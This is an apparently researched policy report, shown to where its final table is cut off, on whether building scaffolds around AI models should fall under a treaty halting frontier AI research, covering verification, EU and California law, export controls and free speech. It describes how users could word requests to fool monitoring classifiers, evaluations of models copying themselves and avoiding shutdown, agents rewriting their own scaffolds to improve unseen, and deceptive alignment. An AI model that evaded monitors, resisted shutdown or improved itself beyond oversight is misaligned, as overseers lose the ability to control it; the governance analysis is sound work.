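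*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban or make violations less likely. The paper takes the November 2025 agreement as its model but leaves open which research a ban should cover. Some, such as rewards for whistleblowers, are for finding secret projects. Others apply to declared "high-risk" organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic would be among these, because they could still sell access to existing models but would have the staff and equipment to break the rules.

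At high-risk organisations, an AI reviewer could screen all research and product code and protect trade secrets by reporting only possible violations. Scher gives a novel training algorithm as an example of what it might flag. Such an algorithm usually has recognisable parts, such as a formula for updating parameters, but improvements to a scaffold can look like routine maintenance. For example, SWE-agent's search tool was improved by making it list matches more concisely. A reviewer that saw only the code would probably have thought this was just a change to the display.

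False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 code changes a month, of which 20 are restricted improvements to a scaffold. A reviewer that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise 18 correct alarms and 499 false ones. Human inspectors would have to investigate about 29 flagged changes for each violation they found. They could reduce false alarms by testing each flagged change on a benchmark, but a change may help one model and not another, as the rewrite of OpenHands did.

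The reviewer would need a scaffold too. Scher mentions Claude Code Review and Cursor's Bugbot as existing tools that inspectors might adapt, and both come from companies that make coding agents. The inspectors would presumably want to improve their reviewer, so a ban on scaffolding research would need an exemption for them. Those improvements might also help other agents that read code.

Organisations could also have to submit their results for approval before publication. This would suit a paper such as *ReAct*, which presents a new method and measures its effect, much better than scaffold code, because open-source developers publish each change as they make it. Scher acknowledges that researchers doing high-risk work would have to change their habit of using public code repositories. A review after publication would come too late, as Anthropic found when it tried to remove copies of Claude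 Code's source.

A similar proposal would make researchers register their plans before starting work. Scher notes that the later effects of research are hard to predict. This may be the main obstacle for scaffolding, since even the developers often learn which changes matter only by testing them.

### Monitoring models while they run

Inspectors might learn more from the text that goes into and out of a model. Scher suggests applying classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to users' prompts, tool calls and model outputs to detect restricted research. Each request contains the full context, so a model provider receives much of the evidence about how a new scaffold works. The provider could also see requests for help writing a scaffold, since many programmers now use agents for that.

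The evidence is hard to interpret. A developer who tests a new planner on a hundred software bugs sends the provider much the same requests as a company fixing a hundred bugs. The provider can't see code that stays on the developer's computer, such as the rules for choosing among several answers. A developer could also split a project between accounts or disguise its purpose. Scher expects a similar problem with any restricted research, because users might find wording that fools the classifier.

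A developer can avoid the provider by running an open-weight model. Under the November 2025 agreement, groups of chips no more powerful than 16 H100s would generally escape monitoring. Sixteen H100s can run many open-weight models, and very small ones run on a home computer. Scher concludes that inference monitoring could give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant chips.

Another mechanism would let monitored chips run only approved models. It would do little to stop scaffold research, because a new scaffold leaves the approved model unchanged. It could limit the results of that research by denying developers a more capable model, but the approval might become outdated. Inspectors might approve a model because it can't carry out AI research with the scaffolds they tried. If someone later writes a better scaffold, the same model may be able to, and the chips would still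 run it. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what an AI system can do, even with training and other efforts to bring out its abilities.

Inspectors could also test models regularly and treat an unexplained improvement as a sign of forbidden research. If scaffolding research were legal, they would have to keep an old scaffold and test new models in it, or they might mistake a better search tool for secret training. If it were restricted, they would also need to test each company's model in its current product. An improvement that appeared only in the product would suggest that the company had improved the scaffold.

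### Why scaffold research leaves little trace in computing hardware

Research on training methods is already harder to detect than a large training run. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than 8 H100s, or about $10^{21}$ FLOP, for around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

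Scaffold developers can often skip that last step, because they can test an idea directly on a finished model. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it processes. Take a model that uses 30 billion parameters per token, and a test of 500 programming tasks with two million tokens each. The whole test requires roughly

$$2 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times 500 \times (2 \times 10^6) = 6 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}$$

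One H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could do this in about 42 hours, and caching would shorten the time considerably. The smallest training run that needs approval under the November 2025 agreement uses about 170 times as much compute. A team that repeated the full test twenty times would use slightly more compute than Barnett's figure for a training innovation, so scaffold research doesn't always use less compute in total. Teams can use much less by trying most of their ideas on a few dozen tasks.

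The FLOP limits in both versions of the treaty count only training, so tests of a scaffold don't count towards them, however much computation they use. Inspectors under the November 2025 agreement would first check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones, since existing services could continue. One way to enforce this, which Scher and colleagues describe, is to connect the chips with slow cables that allow inference but make training impractical. Scaffold experiments would run normally on such a system.

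Most scaffold developers don't need their own chips, because they run their experiments on a model provider's hardware, alongside millions of ordinary requests. Power use, heat and chip purchases might expose a secret training project, but they wouldn't reveal these experiments. Evidence of them could come only from the content of the requests, the code and the people who write it.

### How many people inspectors would have to monitor

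Scher and colleagues consider a research ban practical partly because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, can advance frontier AI. They suggest that officials could interview these researchers and track where they work. Building scaffolding doesn't require such rare skills, so a ban on it would apply to far more people.

The table shows how the work would grow if every person were interviewed once a year and each interviewer could do 250 interviews a year. The population estimates come from Scher and colleagues, except for the number of LangChain users, which comes from LangChain's founder.

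| Group | Approximate size | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 | 20 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | 280 |
| Developers who use LangChain | 1 million | 4,000 |
| Professional software developers | 47 million | 188,000 |

The figure in the last row is too high for a narrow ban on new planners or compaction methods, because most software developers have never designed an agent loop. It could be too low for a ban that counted written instructions as scaffolding, because people who can't program write those too.

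Not everyone would need an interview, because most people obey the law. Scher informally estimates that a credible ban would reduce total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If the same shares applied to a million scaffold developers, the work of 10,000 to 100,000 people would continue. That could exceed the entire frontier research workforce before the ban. The reduction might also be smaller for scaffolding, since a programmer who fixes a company's customer-service agent is unlikely to feel part of a dangerous research project. Whistleblowers would be rarer for the same reason.

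AI agents make compliance harder to check because they can write scaffolds themselves. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. These systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people, especially if they can run on consumer hardware. Closely monitoring an AI system, though, raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. Scher warns that governments could misuse several of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that risk would grow with the number of people under observation.

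An exemption for scaffolding wouldn't necessarily exempt its developers from monitoring. Under *Article IX* of the book's treaty, each government would have to maintain contact with people and organisations in areas "adjacent" to restricted research. Inspectors could interview those researchers, monitor their employment and whereabouts, and place auditors in projects hard to distinguish from restricted research. The November 2025 version omits whereabouts but keeps the other measures. Either version could put developers of general-purpose coding agents under observation, even if everything they did was legal, because their work is so close to model training.

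## How existing law treats software built around a model

Lawmakers in the European Union and California have had to decide where a model ends and the software around it begins. Their rules apply to products and the companies behind them, not research, but they show which wordings cover a scaffold and which don't. Older export controls on encryption and hacking tools defined dangerous software so broadly that they covered a lot of ordinary code, and governments had to revise them.

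### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds components such as a user interface. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system, because it usually has some form of interface. The Act doesn't define "agent", and the Commission calls its thinking on the subject preliminary.

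The EU AI Act places its main duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that an agent and the model inside it may have different providers with different obligations. A model's provider has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, the provider also has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

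A system provider's duties depend mostly on what the system is for. The provider of an agent that fixes an online shop's website has few duties, while an agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk. Stricter requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027.

Neither set of rules prohibits writing a better scaffold. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

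### When a modifier becomes the model's provider

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission compares the training compute of the modification, $C_m$, with that of the original model, $C_0$:

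$$C_m > \frac{C_0}{3}$$

If a model was trained with $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a modifier would need to use more than $10^{24}$ FLOP to pass the test. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently pass the test.

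A scaffold uses no training compute, so $C_m$ is zero and no scaffold can pass. SWE-agent would count the same as a cosmetic change, even though it let GPT-4 Turbo solve more than nine times as many tasks.

Under the current guidance, adding a scaffold like SWE-agent almost certainly doesn't count as a modification that makes someone a model's provider. The guidelines refer to modifying a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system", which treats integration as a separate step. A footnote also names control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the one-third compute threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider. Someone could still argue that a scaffold significantly changes a model's capabilities, since the compute test is only indicative, the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's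 Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

The one exception applies when a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market and another company builds that model into a product sold there. The Commission then treats the second company as the model's provider, regardless of how good the scaffold is.

| What a company does | Provider of the model? | Provider of a system? |
|---|---|---|
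| Sells an agent built on another company's model, already on the EU market | No | Yes |
| Sells an agent built on its own model | Yes | Yes |
| Releases a fine-tuned model, using 10% of the original compute | Probably not | No |
| Releases a fine-tuned model, using 40% of the original compute | Probably | No |
| Sells an agent built on a model whose developer excluded the EU | Yes | Yes |

Scaffolds do affect the compute count when developers use them for training. To find out whether a model passes $10^{25}$ FLOP, a developer has to include the computation that generated any private training data, even data it threw away. Suppose a model with 30 billion active parameters writes 400 billion tokens of agent transcripts, and the developer trains on the best tenth. Writing all of them takes about

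$$2 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times (4 \times 10^{11}) = 2.4 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

All of it counts toward the threshold, though it amounts to only 0.24%. Evaluations don't count, and neither do exploratory experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. A laboratory could therefore test a thousand planners on a finished model without adding to the total.

### Scaffolds in safety evaluations

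Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter applies to models and explicitly not to systems. But the chapter recognises that a model's risks depend on the software around it, so it covers scaffolds through its provisions on testing models.

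Companies that sign the code must test their models with state-of-the-art "elicitation", which means technical work to bring out everything a model can do, for example by adding scaffolding and tools. At a minimum, testers must match the skills of people likely to misuse the model, and the scaffolds and tools that ordinary users are expected to have. They must also consider products built on similar models, if they know of them. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compares eight developers' evaluations with this standard.

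An outright ban on scaffolding research would either need an exemption for evaluators or leave their tests out of date, because companies can't test models with state-of-the-art scaffolds unless someone keeps building them.

The code also covers scaffolds that appear after a model's release. Signatories must update their safety report if they have reason to believe its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. Such reasons include the model gaining access to new tools and a material change in how AI systems use it. If the reason is a change that a signatory deliberately makes to the model, it must update the report before releasing that change. The glossary treats copies of a model with access to different tools as versions of the same model, so this rule could apply to Anthropic if it gave Claude Code a major new toolset.

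If the OpenHands team released the same toolset, the team would have no obligations under the code, but Anthropic might have to reassess Claude once it learned of the release. This puts the burden of testing on a company with the staff to do it, but the company may not know about every scaffold people use with its model.

### Riegler and colleagues on the harness assembler

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that this leaves a gap. They hold that dangerous capabilities belong to the model and scaffold together, so whoever controls the combination and can foresee what it will do should have to assess them. Often that is the "harness assembler", who may not have trained any model. They think none of the Act's roles (provider, deployer, distributor and importer) clearly fits the assembler.

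The one-third test doesn't cover the assembler, for the reason already given. Article 25 of the Act seems more likely to, since a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. But an assembler often starts from an open-weight model, and there may be no earlier high-risk system to modify. An assembler may also use the harness only internally, so the duties that begin when a product reaches the market may never apply. Companies that build on a general-purpose model have some fairly light duties, but these don't include measuring what the model and harness can do together.

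The Act can cover agents that a company uses only internally, because it applies to systems put into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for one's own use. A company that sells an agent under its own name is plainly a system provider. The lack of a named role for companies that build agents therefore leaves a smaller gap than it might seem to. However, the Act does not place a general duty on these companies to find out how capable their agents are.

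Other EU laws already place duties on people who assemble products from parts. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must check the components it uses, including free software, and is responsible for the security of the finished product. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Riegler and colleagues see their proposal as extending this principle.

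They argue that the original developer can't do the whole job because its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and somebody with a better scaffold may get the model to do more. They acknowledge that this is also the best argument for restricting access to the model itself, and consider such restrictions necessary but not sufficient.

Restricting a model can be a blunt measure. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for all customers. A finding about a model used with a particular prompt on a particular task reportedly led to the order. The government lifted it on 30 June, after federal researchers tested the safeguards.

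Riegler and colleagues want evaluators, companies that integrate models, and buyers to report accurately which part of a system produced a result. They don't propose a licence for scaffolds or a ban on writing them, and they admit that this reporting duty would be hard to enforce.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

California nearly passed a law that named the software around a model. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered their "derivatives", including a copy "combined with other software". Its definition of "post-training modification" included giving a model access to tools or data.

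Taken literally, this covers every scaffold around such a model, so even an unaltered copy connected to a calendar by a script is a derivative. The bill was less clear about cheap fine-tuning. Its clause on fine-tuned copies applied only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for $1 million seems to fall outside that clause.

This did not become a rule for programmers, because a "developer" was someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above a set amount of compute and cost. The person who wrote the calendar script had no duties as a developer, but the company that trained the model did. The company's safety plan had to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications. The company also had to take reasonable care to prevent the model or its derivatives from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from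 a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

So a company could have been responsible for the risks of a scaffold that a stranger wrote years later. The bill limited this responsibility in two ways. The duty to be able to shut everything down covered only copies the developer controlled. The definition of critical harm excluded cases where the model was combined with other software and didn't materially contribute to that software's ability to cause the harm. For example, a developer wouldn't have been responsible for harm caused by a hacking program if its model had only written the program's welcome message.

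Critics objected to making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024, before the final amendments, that developers can't predict every use of a model and that the bill would punish them for misuse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for a different reason. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His objection was closer to saying that the bill paid too little attention to the system than too much.

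Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting the original training and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The law has no category for copies combined with other software. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and all frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. It doesn't define "substantially modified", so a developer could dispute whether a new set of tools counts.

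Scaffolds remain in the bill mainly through an exclusion. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. Someone would still have to work out what the model contributed and what the software did, which researchers find hard even on benchmarks, where they can run the same task hundreds of times.

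### Encryption as a munition

Until the late 1990s, the United States controlled most encryption software as if it were a weapon. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), an analysis of how US courts might treat AI restrictions, quotes the definition, which covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". Exporting such software required a licence, and officials treated posting it online as an export.

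The definition described what the code could do, regardless of who wrote it or why, so it covered textbook examples as well as military systems. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had written a small encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. He sued because he wasn't free to teach the method, present it at conferences or publish it. In another case, officials let the engineer Phil Karn export a printed book of encryption code but refused him a licence for a disk containing the same code.

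The United States loosened its export rules for encryption in stages. In 1996, President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the arms list to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. In January 2000, the department let people publish encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the government. Later changes relaxed the rules for products that use encryption only to support some other main purpose. Officials never found a definition that separated dangerous encryption from harmless. They kept a broad one and added exemptions based on how people distributed the code and what the product was for.

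A rule against "software that increases the capabilities of an AI system" would have the same weakness. It would cover both a dangerous planner and the online shop's runbook, and drafters would probably write similar exemptions.

### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and sensitive technologies to control. In December 2013 its members added "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. They defined it as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

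The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement controlled programs specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They didn't control intrusion software itself, because that would have made criminals of people whose computers were infected. A rule on scaffolding would have a similar structure, regulating the software around a model and leaving the model to other rules.

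Security researchers protested when the US Commerce Department published a draft in May 2015. To get a flaw fixed, a researcher often has to show the software's maker how someone could exploit it, and the maker may be in another country. The draft could have required a licence for that conversation. It also threatened the tools that companies use to test their own defences. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

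The department never put that draft into effect, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. They also narrowed the software control from programs that operate or communicate with intrusion software to those that command and control it, and excluded ordinary update tools. The exemption depends on why people share the technology, while the software control depends on what the program does. Revising the controls took four years, and the United States didn't adopt its own version until 2021.

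An exemption based on purpose works well when people can show their purpose, as a researcher can by reporting a flaw to the company whose product has it. It would be harder to apply to scaffolds, because a better search tool for a coding agent is the same tool whether its author wants to fix a shop's website or speed up AI research.

### The exemption for published software

The main US export regulations do not cover most published software. Under section 734.7, software counts as published when it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. If the United States controlled exports of agent scaffolds but kept this exemption, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent would be exempt because anyone can download them, but a company's private scaffold could still need a licence.

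The exemption keeps ordinary code out of the rules without requiring officials to inspect millions of public projects. For a halt to AI research, though, it would be counterproductive. A laboratory could take a scaffold out of the rules by publishing it, and publication is the fastest way for a new method to spread. Drafters could make an exception, as the government did in 2020 for certain computer files that allow people to make guns with 3D printers, but they would again have to distinguish the scaffolds they want to cover from ordinary code.

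Export controls are also less restrictive than a research ban would be. Bernstein was free to write Snuffle and use it at home, but he needed permission to share it.

### Free speech and the publication of scaffold code

A ban on publishing scaffolds in the United States would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Bernstein's case is the obvious precedent. A federal district court ruled in his favour in 1996, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules unlawfully restricted his speech. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. It didn't extend the ruling to object code, the translated form that a computer runs and people can hardly read.

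Mark and Scher apply this distinction to AI. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running models, since people write, read and discuss them, but not a model's weights, which nobody can read as an explanation of anything. They mention scaffolding among the things a regulator might restrict but don't analyse it separately.

By their reasoning, many scaffolds should have a fairly strong claim. The 90-line agent that Barbaste and colleagues published for readers to copy resembles Snuffle, a short program that came with a paper explaining it, and a skills document is written in ordinary English. The scrambled version of Claude Code that Anthropic sends its customers is closer to object code, and its commercial setting may also weaken the claim.

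A government can sometimes restrict protected code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts weighing the government's reasons for regulating it should also consider what the code can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court recognised that code can be both expressive and functional, but still upheld an order that barred a website from publishing a program for decrypting DVDs. A government that wanted to restrict scaffolds would cite these two cases to argue that it was regulating what an agent does when someone runs the code, not the ideas a reader might take from it.

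Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a rule requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, if the procedure has proper safeguards. They expect much more trouble for a rule that classifies AI research as secret, because it would be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before publication, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To defend it, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher support both kinds of restriction in principle, so their doubts about classification carry some weight.

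Most scaffolds probably couldn't meet that standard, because their effects vary so much with the model and the task. The government would have a very weak case against agent loops in general, but a better one against a particular scaffold if tests showed that it made a widely available open-weight model dangerous, since nobody could recall either after publication.

The precedents leave a lot open, however. Mark and Scher stress that *Bernstein* isn't binding. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the 1999 opinion to have a larger group of judges rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. The Supreme Court hasn't settled how far the First Amendment protects software. These cases were about publishing code, and they don't establish a right to develop it inside a company, let alone to run it on a restricted model. The judges also had human readers in mind,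 but an agent can now download a published scaffold and run it without anyone reading it. That gives the government a stronger argument that such code is a working machine rather than speech.

The closest court test of the government's power to keep science secret came in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which Mark and Scher see as the best model for classifying AI research. A federal judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

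## Tests for drawing the line, and the arguments for and against counting scaffolding

To defend a restriction on scaffolding, a government would need a reason for it and a definition of the work it covers. The definition depends on the reason, since a rule to prevent agents from improving themselves would differ from one to stop laboratories from getting around a training cap.

### Arguments for counting scaffolding

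The simplest argument for counting scaffolding is that people encounter a model and its scaffold as one system, so a rule meant to limit what AI can do should cover both. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that an agent's capability comes as much from the scaffolding as from the model, while existing compute thresholds attach no duties to anything that happens after training. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) gives an example from AI development itself, in which agents worked on choosing training data. The same model produced only plans with a weak scaffold, but valid rules for choosing the data with a strong one.

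Critics usually reply that this argument covers too much. The online shop's runbook and a faster test suite also change what the whole system can do, and hardly anyone wants to restrict those. If the finished system is what matters, a government could regulate finished systems without restricting the research.

A second argument is that if a treaty caps training, developers will look for other ways to improve their products, and running a model for longer is an obvious one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) collects estimates of how well this works. On a mathematics benchmark, sampling ten times as many answers helped about as much as using 5.94 times the training compute. On a coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in running compute helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. If that held more widely, a model trained at a cap of $10^{24}$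 FLOP could perform like one trained with $10^{26}$, using a thousand times the running compute. Developers would need a scaffold to make the thousand attempts and pick the best one.

But extra inference compute eventually stops helping. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute might not be able to make good use of most of it, and getting past such a plateau takes substantial research. This is reassuring about a training cap in the short run, but it is also a reason to restrict scaffolding research, which could raise the plateau.

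The third argument concerns agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, describe a self-improving system as fixed parameters $W$ and a scaffold $C$ that the system can change. Let $V_0$ be the quality of its work at the start, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\eta_t$ the improvement in round $t$. They assume that each model has a ceiling $V^*(W)$, the best quality that any scaffold it could build would reach. The improvements then have to satisfy

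$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le V^*(W) - V_0$$

If the system starts at 0.5 and its ceiling is 0.9, all future improvements add up to at most 0.4. They might shrink steadily, such as 0.2, 0.1, then 0.05. Or the system might not improve for nine rounds, then gain 0.3 at once when the agent writes itself a useful testing tool. An inspector who checked only that the parameters hadn't changed would have no warning of the jump.

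The mathematics is sound but doesn't determine where the ceiling is. A ceiling of 0.9 is reassuring if a system becomes dangerous at 0.95, but not if it becomes dangerous at 0.7. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also stress that they assume rather than show that a new scaffold can widen the range of things a fixed model can do. In their benchmark runs, the average improvement per round fell from 0.156 to 0.029 for the stronger of two Claude models, but the agents weren't rewriting their scaffolds. Programmers working before AI tools existed also made smaller and smaller changes over a session, so shrinking changes may be a general feature of editing.

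### Arguments against counting it

Opponents of counting scaffolding as capability research argue that, because a scaffold doesn't change the model's parameters, it can only draw out what training put there. Adding more agents doesn't necessarily help. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proved that picking the best answer from several agents can't beat the ceiling of the best single agent. A majority vote can, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. They tested 30 agents built from two Claude models on 55 tasks, and a majority of the agents failed on the same 23. They didn't test agents from different companies, whose failures might overlap less.

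This is a good argument that a training freeze limits what scaffolds can eventually achieve, but the remaining improvements could still be large, since nobody knows how to find a model's upper limit.

Opponents also point out that many scaffolds help only some models, so a restriction would cover a lot of work that is useful only for those models and only for a while. This argument is less convincing under a training freeze, when a scaffold that fitted one widely used model would stay useful for years. There is also some evidence that the strongest models benefit most. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This process did better than more structured alternatives when the model was strong, but worse when it was of medium strength.

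The most practical objection is that a ban would restrict ordinary programming and the work of people who check whether models are dangerous. Barnes, in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, describes testing whether a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The first step is to write a small amount of code that turns the model into an agent. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, includes a ready-made agent loop with a shell and Python, and can also run Claude Code or Codex.

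Someone who favours a restriction can answer that it needn't cover all scaffolding, and that governments license some people to do what they forbid to others. This answer works only if someone can write the narrower rule.

### Christiano's argument for open work on agents

Another objection is that holding back work on agents could make AI more dangerous later. The best-known version is alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). ARC Evals (later METR) was deciding how much to publish about the agents it tested, and asked him to write it. His main claim was that publishing such results reduces risk, even if they include small improvements in agent design.

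Part of Christiano's reasoning was that agents built from language models are an unusually safe kind of powerful AI. A program like AutoGPT splits a goal into steps that people can read, and the model's guess about what a person would approve of influences each step. Better scaffolds also let a weaker model reach a given level of ability. Christiano thought this reduced the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims.

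His other reason was what he called an overhang. If companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on agents, cheap improvements to agents pile up unused. Once someone starts to invest, AI performance jumps. Working on agents earlier uses up the easy improvements while models are still weak. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it down by about half a day later, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. He also thought a day of safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. If $r$ is the share of a day returned and $v$ is the value of a later day relative to one now, the net effect of a day's acceleration is

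$$rv - 1$$

If half a day comes back ($r = 0.5$) and later days are worth twice as much ($v = 2$), the result is zero. Raising $v$ to 4 makes it +1, while keeping $v$ at 2 and lowering $r$ to 0.2 makes it −0.6. The sign depends entirely on guesses about $r$ and $v$, and Christiano presented it in roughly that way. He was ambivalent about improving agents, tentatively thought it was positive, and strongly discouraged anyone from speeding them up as a way to make AI safer. He was much more confident about the value of understanding what existing systems can do.

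Critics in the discussion that followed doubted that agents would stay readable. They expected companies to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would move the planning inside the model. They saw little evidence in 2023 that splitting up tasks even helped, and pointed out that AutoGPT didn't really work. Christiano offered to bet that tool use and written reasoning would matter more and more. Others objected that work on agents now also teaches people to build better agents later, with stronger models, and that the argument depends on the next jump in ability not being the catastrophic one. Even the most critical of them thought that publishing results about capabilities was probably still good.

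Both sides were partly right. Tool use became central, as Christiano expected. But companies such as Cursor now train models inside their scaffolds and reward them for the final result, which is close to what the critics predicted. The claim about neglect has held up least well, because coding agents are now among the AI companies' main products.

A treaty halting training would change Christiano's argument, which wasn't about a treaty. An overhang could build up whether or not the treaty also banned scaffolding research. If it did, unused improvements to scaffolds would accumulate, and a country that broke the treaty could quickly collect the easiest ones. If scaffolding research stayed legal, governments would at least see those improvements as they came, but years of legal work would give whoever resumed training first a better scaffold to train in.

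One of Christiano's remarks does fit a halt closely. He thought that if existing models turned out to be able to transform the world with the right agent design, the priority would be to notice this, slow down progress beyond GPT-4, and get useful work out of them. That amounts to restricting training and leaving scaffolds alone.

### Six tests applied to six cases

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025 without a precise boundary for restricted research. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk, summarised that part of it as a committee that decides what counts and then bans it. He asked for a category that would be politically viable and still capture most research towards general AI, and he worried that a committee under pressure could pretend to have drawn a good boundary when it hadn't. To get others thinking, he offered several rules that he himself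 called bad ideas:

- Researchers must name a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact.
- Nobody may run searches over very rich spaces of algorithms, or speed up existing ones.
- A system must stop working when somebody removes its knowledge of its field.
- A system is banned if it works well when other researchers copy it into another field.
- A system is banned if testers can use it to do certain listed things.
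- Researchers must explain why their work is promising, in terms specific to their field.

Aaron Scher replied that the team had no good answers about the details and would probably work on them next. Scher's later paper on verification doesn't settle the details either.

Six tests cover most of what people have proposed. Under each one, work counts as restricted research if it meets the condition.

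1. **Parameter change:** it alters a model's parameters.
2. **Measured gain:** it adds at least five points on an agreed public benchmark, with the model held fixed.
3. **Generality:** the result still works well when someone copies it into another field.
4. **Declared purpose:** its developers say they want to make AI more capable in general or speed up AI research.
5. **Who does the work:** it takes place at an organisation on an official high-risk list.
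6. **Finished system:** the resulting agent can do something on a list of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out AI research with little human help.

The cases are invented, but each resembles real work:

- **Retry-loop fix.** The shop's programmer changes its customer-service agent to repeat a request when the connection drops.
- **Database connector.** A small software firm connects agents to the shop's own stock records.
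- **Compaction method.** A university group publishes a better way to shorten an agent's context. It adds six points on each of three benchmarks, and the group says it wants agents to do better on long tasks of every kind.
- **Jointly trained retriever.** A hospital trains a small language model together with its search component to answer questions about treatment guidelines.
- **Scaffold that supplies training records.** An AI company adds logging to the general-purpose coding agent it sells, then trains its next model on the successful runs. It describes the scaffold as a product.
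- **Experiment orchestrator.** A start-up builds a scaffold in which an existing model plans machine-learning experiments, writes the training code, runs it and chooses what to try next. The founders say they want to speed up AI research, and in tests the agent does so with little help.

The verdicts below are original analysis and don't come from any treaty, law or paper.

| Case | Parameter change | Measured gain | Generality | Declared purpose | Who does the work | Finished system |
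|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry-loop fix | Exempt | Unclear | Restricted | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
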